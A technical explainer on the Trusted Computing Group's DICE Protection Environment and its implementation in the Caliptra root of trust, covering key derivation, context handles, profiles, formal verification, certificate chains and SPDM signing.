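# The DICE Protection Environment: Attestation in Caliptra and Its Use in AI Governance

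## DICE attestation and why it needed a protected service

The DICE Protection Environment (DPE) is an isolated service inside a computing device. It holds the secrets the device uses to prove which chip it is and what code it started, and it signs on behalf of the firmware and software above it without giving them access to its keys. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry standards body, designed DPE to fix a weakness in its earlier scheme, the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which required each piece of firmware to protect its own secret.

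### Measurement, attestation and certificates

Querying a remote computer's software reveals little about the computer. If an attacker has replaced the operating system, the replacement can return the original's version number. A company that wants to know what runs on the servers it rents needs evidence that replacement software could not have produced.

That evidence is built from measurements, which in this field are cryptographic hashes of code or configuration. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short value, often 256 or 512 bits. Changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated value, and there is no known practical way to build a second program that hashes to the same value as the first. Each boot stage normally measures the next one before running it, but measuring a stage does not stop it from running. To block unauthorized code, a device can also use secure boot,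 in which each stage verifies a signature on the next (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026, *MJOLNIR*).

In attestation, a device sends its measurements to another party in signed evidence that shows which device it is and what it booted. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026) calls the recipient the verifier. The verifier appraises the evidence against reference values, which are the measurements it expects from good code. A separate party, such as the manufacturer, supplies those values and the credentials that authenticate the device's identity.

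The signing uses key pairs. Whoever holds the private key can sign, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain thing. Certificates form a chain when the public key in one verifies the signature on the next, so a verifier that already trusts the manufacturer's key can follow the signatures down to a key it has never seen.

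DICE makes a device's private key depend on the measurements of its firmware. If the device instead had one fixed key that all its firmware could reach, malware that took over the firmware could use that key to sign good measurements from before the takeover.

### How DICE derives keys from what a device boots

Derivation starts from the Unique Device Secret (UDS), a random value that differs from chip to chip. Under the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), only the DICE, a small piece of hardware or protected boot code, may read it. After every reset the DICE hashes the first code due to run, here layer 0, and mixes the hash with the UDS to get layer 0's Compound Device Identifier (CDI):

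```
CDI(0) = HMAC(UDS, H(layer 0))
```

H is a hash function, and HMAC is a standard way of hashing a message together with a secret key. The manufacturer may instead hash the two values joined end to end, but HMAC protects the UDS better because it gives as many bits of security as the hash has, compared with about half for the plain hash. Both methods are one-way, so someone who knows the CDI and the measurement still cannot recover the UDS. The DICE then shuts off access to the UDS until the next reset, erases any remnants from memory, and passes control and the CDI to layer 0.

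*The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020) describes two resulting properties. Any change to the measured code produces a different CDI, and no one can predict the new CDI because only the DICE can access the UDS.

The same computation repeats up the stack. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a detailed recipe for implementers, puts the current layer's CDI where the UDS stood:

```
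CDI(n+1) = KDF(CDI(n), measurement of layer n+1)
```

KDF stands for key derivation function, a one-way function that makes a new secret from an old one and other input. In Google's version, the measurement is a hash over the code, the configuration, the authority that approved the code, a one-byte mode (normal, debug or recovery, for example) and an optional hidden value. A device therefore ends up with different secrets in debug mode than in normal mode, even if it boots identical code.

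Each layer also derives a key pair from its CDI. It runs the CDI through the KDF again, with a fixed salt, and uses the output as the seed for a private key. Because this process uses no fresh randomness, the same code on the same chip produces the same key at every boot, and the device never has to store it.

Before layer n starts layer n+1, it works through these steps:

1. It measures layer n+1 and computes CDI(n+1).
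2. It derives the key pair that belongs to CDI(n+1).
3. It signs, with its own private key, a certificate that ties the new public key to the new measurement.
4. It destroys or locks its own CDI and hands CDI(n+1) and the certificate upward.

At the bottom of the chain, an outside authority certifies the public key derived from the UDS, usually when the factory provisions the chip.

Take a device with three layers: a bootloader, an operating system and an application, with measurements m0, m1 and m2.

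```
CDI(0) = KDF(UDS,    m0)    bootloader
CDI(1) = KDF(CDI(0), m1)    operating system
CDI(2) = KDF(CDI(1), m2)    application
```

An attacker now replaces the operating system with a modified one, so m1 becomes m1*. CDI(0) stays the same because the bootloader is intact. CDI(1) changes because m1* is one of its inputs. CDI(2) also changes, even though the application is unchanged, because CDI(2) is derived from CDI(1). So the operating system and the application both have new keys.

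The bootloader still signs a valid certificate for the doctored system, but the certificate contains m1*, which isn't on the verifier's list of measurements. The attacker would rather present the old certificate, which contains m1, but using it requires the old private key. That key is derived from the old CDI(1), which can be recomputed only from CDI(0) or the UDS, and both are inaccessible by the time the doctored system runs.

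Legitimate updates have the same effect, which is a real drawback. Huber and colleagues, who work on recovering hacked internet-connected devices, point out that an update to the boot code gives the device a new identity that the managing server can't predict. The server then can't recognise the device or confirm that the update was installed. They propose an extension, DICE++, that preserves the identity across updates. The Trusted Computing Group leaves manufacturers to decide how often layer 0 changes and to deal with the consequences.

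The DICE does not measure itself, and a manufacturer's update to it need not change any CDI. A verifier has to trust the DICE, which makes it part of the device's root of trust, the portion that everything else relies on to behave correctly but cannot check.

### The weakness: every layer holds its own secret

The scheme works only as long as the CDIs stay secret, and in plain DICE, firmware must protect them. Layer 1 receives CDI(1) as a value in memory. Its code derives the keys, signs with them and erases what it no longer needs. A kernel or hypervisor that keeps running after starting other programs must protect its CDI the whole time.

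A CDI is also long-lived, because it comes out the same at every boot until somebody changes that layer or one beneath it, which may not happen for years. Someone who reads CDI(1) once can therefore copy it to another machine and compute layer 1's private key there. They can also put any measurement they like into the formula for CDI(2) and certify an application that never ran on the device. They can't work out CDI(0) from CDI(1), which limits the damage somewhat.

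The Trusted Computing Group warns in its hardware requirements that a leaked CDI may expose a device to replay and impersonation. It suggests making the CDI obsolete, for instance by updating the code that leaked it. But the old certificates will still verify, so the verifier also has to stop accepting the old measurement.

The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Protection Environment* (2024), the draft specification of the DPE, lists exploitable bugs, side channels (clues such as timing or power use that reveal a secret) and ordinary memory management as ways a CDI can leak. For example, an operating system that writes memory to disk before hibernating may write a CDI along with it. A device built from many vendors' components may also contain many separate implementations of the same cryptography, each of which could contain errors.

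Larger machines had long addressed this with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that keeps keys away from firmware. Over a billion devices contain one, according to *DICE DPE* (2023) by Mattoon, who co-chairs the TCG's DICE Work Group. But a TPM can be bigger than the smallest devices that need protection. DICE gave such devices hardware protection for the UDS and left the measurements and keys above it to firmware.

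### What the DPE changes

The DPE holds the CDIs and private keys instead of the layers. Before a layer starts the next one, it sends the DPE a command containing the next layer's measurement. The DPE computes the new CDI internally and returns a context handle, an opaque value that refers to its record for that component. When the layer needs a signature, it sends the DPE the handle and the data, and the DPE returns the signature.

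A handle is much less useful to an attacker than a CDI, because it works only once, and only from the session and the part of the system that the DPE has tied it to. The derivation itself can stay the same, so a designer should be able to convert an existing DICE system to use a DPE.

The Trusted Computing Group requires some hardware-backed isolation for a DPE's secrets but doesn't specify how strong it must be. A separate security processor qualifies, and so does an operating system kernel that relies on the processor's ordinary memory protection. A verifier that knows only that a device has a DPE therefore knows little about how well the secrets are protected. It also needs to know where the DPE runs.

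The draft also states that using a DPE "does not fully compensate for potential vulnerabilities in device firmware". The reason is fairly clear from its example boot sequence, in which the boot code supplies the hash of the first firmware component and that component supplies the hash of the second. An attacker who controls the first component can submit the hash of the genuine second component and then start different code. An attacker who compromises a component after it has been correctly measured can use its live handle to obtain signatures, and the recorded measurement will still be that of the good code.

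The protected service forces an attacker to stay on the device to do any of this, rather than leave with a secret that works for years. That is a useful gain, but a smaller one than a quick reading of the launch announcement would suggest. Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification secures sensitive information while enhancing device performance* (2025) states that firmware "no longer needs to be trusted to carry out sensitive DICE operations". This is true of handling keys, but firmware still needs as much trust as before to report what runs next.

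### A specification still in draft

The first draft of the DPE specification dates from 15 December 2021. In June 2022, the working group labelled the second a final draft with complete technical content, but continued to change it. In September 2022, the group added a feature for moving sessions. It removed that feature in May 2023 and introduced localities, which a DPE uses to tell where in the system a command comes from.

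The group released a February 2023 draft for public review that spring and promised in Trusted Computing Group's *Latest DICE specification from TCG offers interoperability and user-friendly implementation* (2023) that silicon vendors would be able to market ready-made DICE blocks. Revision 0.13, dated 17 January 2024, went out for a second public review. The "Version 1.0" on its cover is easy to misread, because the same page labels the text a work in progress and carries a warning not to design products based on it. In a slide deck two months later, Mihalcea, an Arm engineer, described the DPE as still being standardised and suggested that formal modelling could resolve remaining issues.

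A final version 1.0 of the DPE specification was probably never published, though the record is unclear. The launch announcement is dated 12 January 2025, but the TCG's website shows that same date on several older posts, and the announcement links to the February 2023 draft. The site also dates the 2023 review announcement 21 May, three days after McCann (2023) published the same text in the trade press as *Latest DICE specification from TCG offers interoperability and user-friendly implementation*. A second trade report of the launch, Joosting's *TCG computing DICE specification secures sensitive information, boosts performance*, has no date that could settle the question. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG News Releases* for May 2025 to September 2026 do not mention a final DPE text, and the group's current DICE page lists the specification without a version number. Revision 0.13 is the safest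 text to cite, and 2025 is at best a tentative launch year.

On 1 December 2025, the Trusted Computing Group published version 1.00 of a companion document, the DPE Command Response Buffer specification. It defines a hardware interface for carrying commands and responses between a client and a DPE, and a way to tell localities apart across that interface.

### Caliptra

Chip designers began using the specification before its text was final. The most prominent user is Caliptra, an open-source root of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project and announced it in October 2022, and the CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware organisation, hosts it. Caliptra is a block of circuitry with its own firmware, designed for chipmakers to build into datacentre processors and accelerators so that customers of different vendors get a root of trust whose design they can read. Version 2.0,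 which the founders announced in October 2024, adds a second controller whose functions include receiving firmware updates for the surrounding chip. MacDonald and colleagues report that Caliptra now ships in production. Another implementation, Trusted Firmware-M's *DICE Protection Environment*, provides a similar service but is still unfinished.

Caliptra's DPE is part of its runtime firmware. In 2026, MacDonald and colleagues searched that firmware with teams of AI agents and found 37 previously unknown security-relevant bugs that its maintainers confirmed. That count covers the whole runtime, not just the DPE, and includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with some further capability, such as physical access. The paper also describes a serious earlier flaw, in which the runtime accepted certain commands without checking the caller's privilege level or the memory address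 it supplied. This made arbitrary direct memory access possible. Moving every layer's secrets into one service means that far less code has to be correct, but a mistake in that code can expose all of them.

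## Deriving contexts and signing through the DPE

A DPE keeps a record, called a context, for each component. The context contains at least the component's CDI, and usually certificates and other data. The component is the DPE's client and has a handle that refers to its context.

The Trusted Computing Group illustrates the commands with a device that boots two pieces of firmware and then answers a challenge from a verifier.

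### From reset to a signed answer

The device first runs its ROM, code that the manufacturer permanently built into the chip. The ROM starts firmware 1, which starts firmware 2. In the table, h0 to h4 are successive handles.

| Client | Command | What the DPE holds afterwards | What the client holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROM | OpenSession | a session | its end of the session |
| ROM | InitializeContext, with the UDS | a context containing the UDS | h0 |
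| ROM | DeriveContext, with h0 and the hash of firmware 1 | firmware 1's CDI and certificate | h1, to pass to firmware 1 |
| Firmware 1 | DeriveContext, with h1 and the hash of firmware 2 | firmware 2's CDI and the certificates so far | h2, to pass to firmware 2 |
| Firmware 2 | GetCertificateChain, with h2 | the same context | the chain and h3 |
| Firmware 2 | CertifyKey, with h3 | the same context | a leaf certificate and h4 |
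| Firmware 2 | Sign, with h4 and the challenge | no context for firmware 2 | the signature |

OpenSession sets up an encrypted channel in one exchange of messages. The ROM authenticates the DPE, typically using a public key it already has. The DPE accepts commands from any client without authenticating it, so a client shows its right to use a context by presenting that context's handle.

InitializeContext creates the first context. Here the ROM passes in the UDS, though on other chips the DPE may have its own access to one. Either way, the DPE must not start another real context from that UDS until the next reset. Otherwise malware that arrived later could start a second chain from it and submit arbitrary measurements.

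DeriveContext computes the CDI. By default it also issues a certificate for the new component and discards the parent's context, so the ROM then has only firmware 1's handle, which it passes on. Firmware 1 makes the same call for firmware 2 but forbids further derivation, because firmware 2 is the last layer.

CertifyKey derives a key pair from the context and returns a leaf certificate for the public key. Sign derives the same private key and signs the challenge with it. Both commands accept a label, which lets one component have separate keys for separate purposes. The component has to give both commands the same label, or the signature won't match the certificate. Firmware 2 sends the verifier the signature, the leaf certificate and the chain above it. The verifier picks a new challenge each time, so an attacker can't reuse an old signature.

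GetCertificateChain, CertifyKey and Sign all destroy the context unless the client sets the `retain-context` argument. The simplified pseudocode omits this argument, even where it shows a new handle coming back. Its Sign call returns no handle, so firmware 2 can answer only one challenge. A product based on this example, such as a server that has to prove its state every hour, must set the argument every time. Otherwise it will probably need a reboot to get a context back, since firmware 1's context is gone too.

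### What stops a stolen or guessed handle

Anyone who can use a component's handle can sign as that component. The DPE therefore has to enforce these rules:

- Nobody can guess a handle in practice. If it is an index into the DPE's memory, it should be random and at least 16 bytes long. A DPE can also encrypt the whole context and give the client the ciphertext as its handle, with at least 128 bits of security and protection against tampering.
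- A handle works once. The command that uses it also invalidates it, and returns a new one if the context survives.
- A handle works in one session only.
- A handle works from one locality only. The DPE learns the locality from the hardware, for example from the processor's privilege mode or from which device on a bus sent the command. Clients can't declare their own.

Suppose firmware 1 keeps its context after starting firmware 2, because it will start more components later. Firmware 1 then has its own live handle, and the two components share a session and a locality. An attacker takes over firmware 2 and tries to get a signature from firmware 1's key.

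The attacker's Sign command comes through the right session and from the right locality, so neither of those rules stops it. In a shared session, the unguessable handle keeps the child from acting as its parent. If the attacker uses firmware 2's handle, the command signs with firmware 2's key, not firmware 1's. An old firmware 1 handle, perhaps left behind in memory, fails because firmware 1 has already used it. The attacker would have to guess the current handle, a 16-byte random value, which is infeasible.

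This fails if the attacker can read firmware 1's memory and copy the live handle. The attacker can then use the copy to get a signature. Firmware 1's next command will fail, which may reveal the theft, but by then the attacker has the signature. Giving firmware 2 its own session helps only if the attacker can't also read firmware 1's session keys. A separate locality is the stronger fix because the hardware reports it.

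A parent could also keep a copy of the handle it passes to its child. The child can make that copy useless by calling RotateContextHandle as soon as it starts, which replaces the handle, provided the parent hasn't used the copy first.

Simple devices can do without handles. Each session can have one default context, which the DPE uses whenever a command contains no handle. The client then doesn't have to track handles, but only sessions and localities separate one component from another.

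### The choices in DeriveContext

Much of designing a DPE system is choosing the arguments to DeriveContext. One argument determines whether the caller keeps its own context. A bootloader that starts one program and finishes can let the DPE discard its context. A hypervisor that starts many virtual machines has to keep its context, and it receives a new handle to that context along with the child's handle.

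The caller also decides whether the child may derive contexts of its own. An operating system needs to, but an application usually doesn't. If the caller forbids it, the DPE rejects any DeriveContext command that uses the child's context. In an X.509 certificate, the common format on the web, the DPE should also set the path length to zero. A verifier that checks this field will reject any certificate authority below the child, so the limit doesn't depend on the DPE alone.

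By default, the DPE issues a separate certificate for each component. If the caller turns this off, the DPE adds the component's measurement to the context and includes it in the next certificate it issues, which may be the leaf. No client can remove or alter the measurement before then. This shortens the chain and saves time during boot, because the DPE makes fewer signatures and public-key operations are slow on small chips. However, the certificates are less detailed because several components share one, and GetCertificateChain returns an error until the DPE has certified all the measurements it has accumulated.

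The caller can put the child in another locality, for instance when a security processor starts the main processor's firmware. It can also open a new encrypted session for the child in the same command. A context can't move from a locality without encrypted sessions to one that has them.

A caller can set another argument to make the DPE mix information about itself into the derivation. In the sample profile that accompanies the draft, this can put the DPE's own certificate chain inside the component's certificate. The chain partly meets a verifier's need to know where a DPE runs, but every vendor can format it differently, so the verifier needs the vendor's help to read it.

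#### Exporting a CDI

A caller can ask the DPE to derive a CDI and return it. The draft doesn't explain the purpose, but presumably this lets a component continue with plain DICE or run its own DPE at a higher layer.

Export brings back the weakness of plain DICE, because the DPE keeps no context for the exported CDI and cannot control its use. The Trusted Computing Group therefore makes export hard to do by accident. Export is off by default, and a context can export only if its parent could, so once a caller turns export off for a context, no context below it can export either. The DPE must also issue a certificate that marks the CDI as exported. A verifier that requires keys to stay inside the DPE can reject any chain with that mark.

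#### Updating running components

DICE normally assumes a reboot after an update. A recursive DeriveContext avoids one by changing a context and everything already derived from it.

Suppose an operator replaces firmware 1 while firmware 2 keeps running. The recursive command supplies the hash of the new firmware 1. Under the sample profile, the DPE computes a new CDI for firmware 1, then recomputes firmware 2's CDI from that value and the measurement it saved earlier. Firmware 2's code and handle stay the same, but its key changes, so it needs a new leaf certificate before it can attest again. It may also lose access to data it encrypted under the old CDI. According to the draft, such updates will probably be rare.

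DestroyContext has a recursive option as well, which removes a context together with all its descendants.

### Sealing data to a future measurement

A DPE can also seal data by encrypting it under a key derived from a context, so that only a client with the same context can unseal it. A disk key sealed this way can't be unsealed if the device boots different software. Simulation contexts prevent legitimate updates from causing the same lockout. Before an update, a client creates a simulation context, adds the measurements expected after the update, and seals the disk key to the result. The DPE does not sign or unseal with a simulation context, so nobody can use one to impersonate software that isn't running. After the reboot, the new software has a real context with the same CDI and can unseal the key. The Seal command uses a symmetric key inside the DPE, while DeriveSealingPublicKey returns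 a public key that anyone can use to seal data without contacting the DPE. A policy can add conditions such as a minimum software version.

### Why every DPE follows a profile

The draft leaves open how strongly hardware isolates the DPE, how clients exchange messages with it, and which algorithms it uses. A client might reach its DPE over a network, over a bus, or by a function call. Most commands are also optional, but a DPE must support DeriveContext, DestroyContext, and at least one of Sign and Unseal.

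The draft leaves open several dozen choices that affect clients, including the key derivation, the certificate format, the maximum message size and which optional commands to support. Each DPE must therefore conform to a profile, a document that settles all of these choices. Otherwise, a DPE could follow the draft but sign with an algorithm the client doesn't support or issue certificates the client can't parse. A client can read the profile with the GetProfile command if the DPE supports that command. The draft's sample profile uses SHA-256 for derivation and Ed25519 for signatures.

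Mattoon presented the DPE in 2023 as a solution to vendors having too many ways to implement DICE, which led to errors and incompatible products. Profiles only partly solve this problem, since anyone can write one without registering it, but they do make the differences explicit.

A profile doesn't have to specify the strength of isolation, which doesn't affect whether a client and a DPE can interoperate. A verifier therefore can't rely on the profile to determine how safe the secrets are. The verifier also can't assume that a DPE supports attestation, because one that supports only sealing meets the minimum requirements.

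### Trusted Firmware-M

Trusted Firmware-M is open-source firmware for the secure side of small Arm processors. Its DPE starts later than the one in the draft's example, so early boot stages record their measurements in shared memory. When the DPE starts, it derives the first contexts from that record and then passes a handle to the main processor's first bootloader.

According to Trusted Firmware-M's documentation, each handle has a 16-bit index and 16 random bits, whereas the draft recommends 16 random bytes. A caller who knows the index therefore needs at most 65,536 guesses. The service mainly protects a context by recording the ID of the client that owns it and rejecting handles from any other client. This works well between clients with different IDs but does little between two pieces of code that share an ID.

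The documentation describes DeriveContext, GetCertificateChain and CertifyKey, and lists Seal and Unseal as not implemented. Sign and DestroyContext don't appear in it, so the documented commands don't meet the draft's minimum. A client can still attest by generating its own key pair and having CertifyKey certify the public key, but then the private key is held outside the DPE.

Its certificates use CBOR Web Token, a compact binary format, while the sample profile uses X.509, so a verifier written for one can't read the other. To find bugs, the developers fuzz the service, which means they send it many altered commands and watch for failures. This testing can't show that no bugs remain.

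### Proving DPE code correct

Formal verification is meant to give stronger assurance through a computer-checked mathematical proof that code meets a precise description of what it should do. The first results were for plain DICE. Mihalcea describes DICE*, a verified version of the DICE engine and layer 0. Its goals included correctness, confidentiality and resistance to side channels, and it ran no slower than an unverified version.

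*PulseCore* (Ebner, Martínez et al., 2025) extends this to a DPE written in Pulse, a language in which the programmer writes code and proof together. The paper proves that every session follows the DICE order, with the firmware layers booting in sequence, and that simultaneous operations in different sessions don't interfere. The second result is valuable because mistakes in concurrent code often appear only under rare timing, which makes them hard to catch by testing.

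The verified DPE signs and issues X.509 certificates through function calls, in plaintext sessions, and does not support sealing. PulseCore proofs show that a function's result is correct if it returns, but generally not that it returns. The draft's requirement that no client input can make a DPE unresponsive therefore needs separate evidence.

Function calls avoid the code that reads incoming messages, which is a risky part of most DPEs. An attacker controls the bytes in these messages, and a parsing error in C can corrupt memory next to the secrets. DPE messages use CBOR, a binary format for structured data, in a variant meant to give each value exactly one encoding. In *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic*, Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues (2025) produced the first proof that it does. They also built a tool that takes a description of a message format, checks that the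 format is unambiguous, and generates verified code to read and write messages in that format. They adapted the DPE's message definitions to pass this check and connected the resulting code to the Pulse DPE.

Verification seems to slow the DPE only slightly, though the evidence is indirect. Ebner and colleagues report the size of their DPE (about 3,000 lines of Pulse, which become 1,955 lines of Rust or 2,315 of C) but not its speed. Ramananandro and colleagues timed their verified message code on artificial data against two unverified libraries, including QCBOR, which Trusted Firmware-M uses. The test most like a DPE command used a record with eight numbers. The verified code took 3.33 microseconds to check and read the record and 0.57 to write it, compared with 1.91 and 0.23 for QCBOR. It was also slower on very large nested arrays, but it looked up entries in a large table about twice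 as fast.

An extra 1.8 microseconds or so per record is small compared with the time for a signature, which took 37 to 52 microseconds in the same paper. These timings come from server and workstation processors, and a small security controller would be slower at every operation.

The human effort required is much greater. The CBOR library alone needed 6,000 lines of specification and 26,000 of implementation and proof. Mihalcea asked in 2024 whether current tools could produce verified code that engineers can still read and maintain. The Rust output is short enough to read, but the proof no longer applies once someone edits the code by hand, so a company that adopted it would need staff who can work in Pulse.

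## How Caliptra builds and certifies its evidence

Caliptra is part of a larger chip, the system on a chip (SoC). The SoC's other components send it commands through a mailbox, a shared buffer that only one component can use at a time. The hardware attaches the sender's bus identity to each command, and Caliptra uses that identity as the DPE locality.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v1.0* defines Caliptra's DPE profile, which uses SHA-384 for hashes and ECDSA on the P-384 elliptic curve for signatures. The profile's eight listed commands include DeriveContext, CertifyKey and Sign but not Seal or Unseal, so Caliptra's DPE can attest but can't seal data. Unlike in the draft's usual picture, a Caliptra context holds measurements, and Caliptra recomputes the CDI from them whenever a client needs a key.

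### The measurements taken at boot

Caliptra runs its own ROM, then a small loader called the first mutable code (FMC), then the runtime firmware that contains the DPE. When the runtime starts, it fills the DPE in this order:

1. It creates the default context and records a measurement of itself, with the type RTJM. This context belongs to a locality reserved for Caliptra, so no other component can use it.
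2. It hashes the register that lists which components may use the mailbox and records the result with the type MBVP. If someone enables an extra mailbox user, the evidence changes.
3. It records each measurement that the SoC sent while Caliptra's ROM was still running. The SoC may start some firmware before the runtime exists, so the ROM stores these measurements until the runtime can process them.

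Each step derives a new context from the previous one, producing a chain of records with RTJM at the root. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.1* lists a digest of Caliptra's configured initialization values (CCIV) in place of MBVP among the contexts created at boot.

After that, SoC firmware adds its own measurements. It can call DeriveContext, which gives it full control over the new context, or the simpler STASH_MEASUREMENT, which always extends the default context. CHIPS Alliance intends STASH_MEASUREMENT for firmware that rarely changes and can't keep up with revisions to the DPE commands. The command also accepts a security version number, which a vendor raises when it fixes a vulnerability. In version 1.0, neither the DPE's record nor the leaf certificate has a field for that number, so a verifier can't read it from either.

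### Caliptra reports only what the SoC submits

For most SoC firmware, Caliptra receives only a hash of the code, so it will certify the hash even if it is false. If a bootloader submits no hash for the operating system it starts, the evidence won't include that operating system. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the main specification, therefore requires the SoC to measure the code and configuration it boots and send those measurements to Caliptra.

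In version 1.0, Caliptra also depends on another SoC component to load its firmware. Caliptra verifies that firmware but can't measure the component that delivered it. In *Caliptra Security Assessment*, Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues (2023) concluded that the delivering component is therefore the real starting point for the SoC's measurements. They recommended that Caliptra load its own firmware from flash storage.

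CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1* describes two ways to build a chip. Passive mode works as in version 1.0. In subsystem mode, Caliptra loads the firmware of a companion controller, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), so it no longer has to rely on another component to report what that firmware is.

Version 2.0.1 can also check SoC firmware against a signed manifest of up to 127 image hashes. The SoC requests a check of an image, and Caliptra approves or rejects its hash. But the SoC does not have to supply a manifest or act on the result, so compromised SoC firmware can ignore a rejection.

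### Deriving a component's key

Each context has a record of 104 bytes in version 1.0:

| Field | Bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Current measurement | 48 | The latest hash that a client submitted for this context |
| Cumulative measurement | 48 | A hash over every measurement submitted for this context |
| Type | 4 | A short identifier, such as RTJM |
| Locality | 4 | The locality to which the context belongs |

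When a client calls CertifyKey or Sign, the runtime collects the records on the path from the client's context back to the root. It puts the client's label in front and derives the key:

```
M   = label || record(current) || record(parent) || ... || record(root)
CDI = KDF(runtime firmware's CDI, label, M)
key = P-384 key pair generated from CDI
```

The bars denote concatenation, and the KDF is a NIST-standard function based on HMAC. The first input is a secret that the FMC derived from its own CDI. In the code that Kisliakov and colleagues examined, the FMC mixed in the hashes of the runtime firmware and its accompanying manifest.

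For example, an operating system started by an SoC bootloader has four records in its path: the operating system, the bootloader, MBVP and RTJM. M therefore contains 4 × 104 = 416 bytes, plus the label.

If the SoC boots a different bootloader, both measurements in the bootloader's record change, which alters 96 of the 416 bytes. That is enough to give the operating system a new CDI and a new key, as in plain DICE. A component on a branch that doesn't pass through the bootloader keeps its key.

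The same firmware also gets a different key if it runs in another locality or if the SoC submits the same measurements in a different order. Version 2.0.1 uses the same 104-byte record, so the same arithmetic applies.

The runtime puts the CDI and the private key in separate slots of a key vault, which is hardware storage that software can use but not read, and erases both after the command. A bug that exposes ordinary memory would therefore not expose either. An attacker who controls the runtime could still insert records for software that never ran, because the runtime assembles M.

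### The certificate chain

A verifier follows five certificates from the manufacturer down to the component:

| Certificate | What its key represents | Which key signs it |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID (initial device identity) | The chip as manufactured | The manufacturer's |
| LDevID (local device identity) | The chip under its present owner | IDevID |
| FMC Alias | The chip running this FMC | LDevID |
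| Runtime Alias | The chip running this FMC and runtime | FMC Alias |
| DPE leaf | A component and everything on its path | Runtime Alias |

The LDevID key also depends on field entropy, random data programmed into the chip after manufacture. This lets a new owner establish an identity that the previous owner did not have. GetCertificateChain returns the first four certificates, but it includes the IDevID certificate only if the SoC supplied it to Caliptra during the current boot. Otherwise the verifier must get it elsewhere.

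The leaf contains the component's public key and one entry for each record on its path, up to 24 in version 1.0 and 32 in version 2.0.1. Each entry lists the current measurement, the cumulative measurement (which Caliptra's documents call the journey), the type and the locality. The leaf omits components on other branches. To cover a whole SoC, a verifier needs either several leaves or one leaf from a context that descends from every measurement.

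Version 1.0 puts the journey value first in the list of firmware hashes and the current value second, while version 2.0.1 keeps only the current value in that list and moves the journey value to a separate field. Software that takes the first hash from every leaf will get the journey value from version 1.0 and the current value from version 2.0.1, so it will read the wrong value on one of them.

The published leaf format marks the key as allowed to sign certificates but marks its holder as not being a certificate authority. The internet standard for X.509 forbids that combination, and a strict certificate library might reject it, so anyone writing a verifier should test it against certificates from real chips.

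Caliptra also provides evidence outside the DPE, using 32 platform configuration registers. Firmware can only extend a register, which means hashing its old value together with a new measurement. The QUOTE_PCRS command signs all 32 values along with a random number from the caller. Each STASH_MEASUREMENT call adds its measurement to both the DPE and one of these registers, so a verifier can compare the two records.

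### Signing for SPDM

Servers commonly authenticate their devices with the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard in which a requester asks questions and a responder on the device answers. Caliptra does not have to run the responder. CHIPS Alliance expects it to run on the SoC's application processor in passive mode, or on the MCU in subsystem mode, and to use Caliptra for signatures. A typical exchange works like this:

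1. The requester asks for the device's certificates. The responder gets the upper chain with GetCertificateChain and its own leaf with CertifyKey.
2. The requester sends a challenge containing a new random number.
3. The responder hashes the relevant messages, including the challenge, and passes the hash to Sign with the label it used for CertifyKey.
4. The requester checks the signature against the leaf and follows the chain up to the manufacturer's key.

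Caliptra signs the hash without checking what the messages contain. An SPDM responder can also send its own list of measurements, and a valid signature shows only that the responder sent that list. The measurements in the leaf are better evidence because they come from the DPE's records, although the SoC submitted most of those measurements too.

### Who may ask for a certificate

Caliptra assigns each mailbox user one of two privilege levels. The signed Caliptra firmware image specifies the one component that has level PL0, and all others have level PL1. Malware elsewhere in the SoC can't promote itself to PL0 without a new signed image.

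PL0 can use CertifyKey to get an X.509 certificate. A PL1 component can get only a certificate signing request, which it must submit to a certificate authority. Caliptra signs the request with its Runtime Alias key, so the authority can check that it came from a genuine Caliptra before issuing a certificate. The version 1.0 text is confusing because it reserves CertifyKey for PL0 but also directs PL1 callers to use it for certificate signing requests. Version 2.0.1 clarifies that the restriction applies only to X.509 certificates.

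In version 2.0.1, only PL0 can export a CDI, but Caliptra returns a 32-byte handle instead of the secret. PL0 can sign with that handle and later revoke it.

The DPE has room for a fixed number of contexts, and a component could fill the table by calling DeriveContext repeatedly. Each privilege level therefore has a limit:

| Version | PL0 | PL1 | Adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8 | 16 | No |
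| 2.0.1 | 16 | 16 | Yes, by PL0 |
| 2.1 | 32 | 32 | Yes, by PL0 |

In version 2.0.1, boot can use up to ten of PL0's contexts: one for RTJM, one for MBVP and up to eight for measurements that the ROM stored. That leaves at least six for later firmware unless PL0 changes the division. A PL1 component can't create contexts in PL0's locality, so it can't use up PL0's share. But it can use up PL1's share and prevent other PL1 components from creating contexts, because all PL1 components share one limit.

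### Updating Caliptra while the SoC runs

Caliptra can replace its own firmware without restarting the rest of the SoC. When the new image arrives, the runtime locks the mailbox and resets Caliptra. The ROM then verifies the image, and the FMC records the new runtime's hash in two registers. One holds only the latest hash. The other holds the journey, which distinguishes a chip that started with version B from one that started with version A and then moved to B:

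```
started with B:                H(0 || B)
started with A, updated to B:  H(H(0 || A) || B)
```

The difference is useful if version A had a serious bug, since an attacker might have exploited it before the update.

The DPE's contexts remain in memory during the reset, so the new runtime has to validate them. It checks that the contexts form a proper tree with RTJM at the root and that the root context matches the hardware registers. It also checks that unused contexts have no leftover tags, which are numbers that clients can use to look up measurements.

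The runtime disables attestation if any check fails, or if Caliptra was reset in the middle of an operation, because the reset may have left its memory corrupt. To disable attestation, the runtime replaces the CDI with zeros and derives a new key from them. Caliptra can still produce signatures, but they should fail when a verifier checks them against the certificate chain. Only a cold reset, which starts Caliptra again from the beginning, restores attestation.

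This lets the SoC continue to boot for diagnosis and error reports. But a remote verifier gets a bad signature and can't tell from it whether Caliptra disabled attestation or someone forged the evidence. Firmware on the SoC can use the FW_INFO command to check whether attestation is disabled.

A successful update also changes every DPE key, because the runtime's CDI depends on the runtime's hash. An SPDM responder then needs a new leaf certificate and chain.

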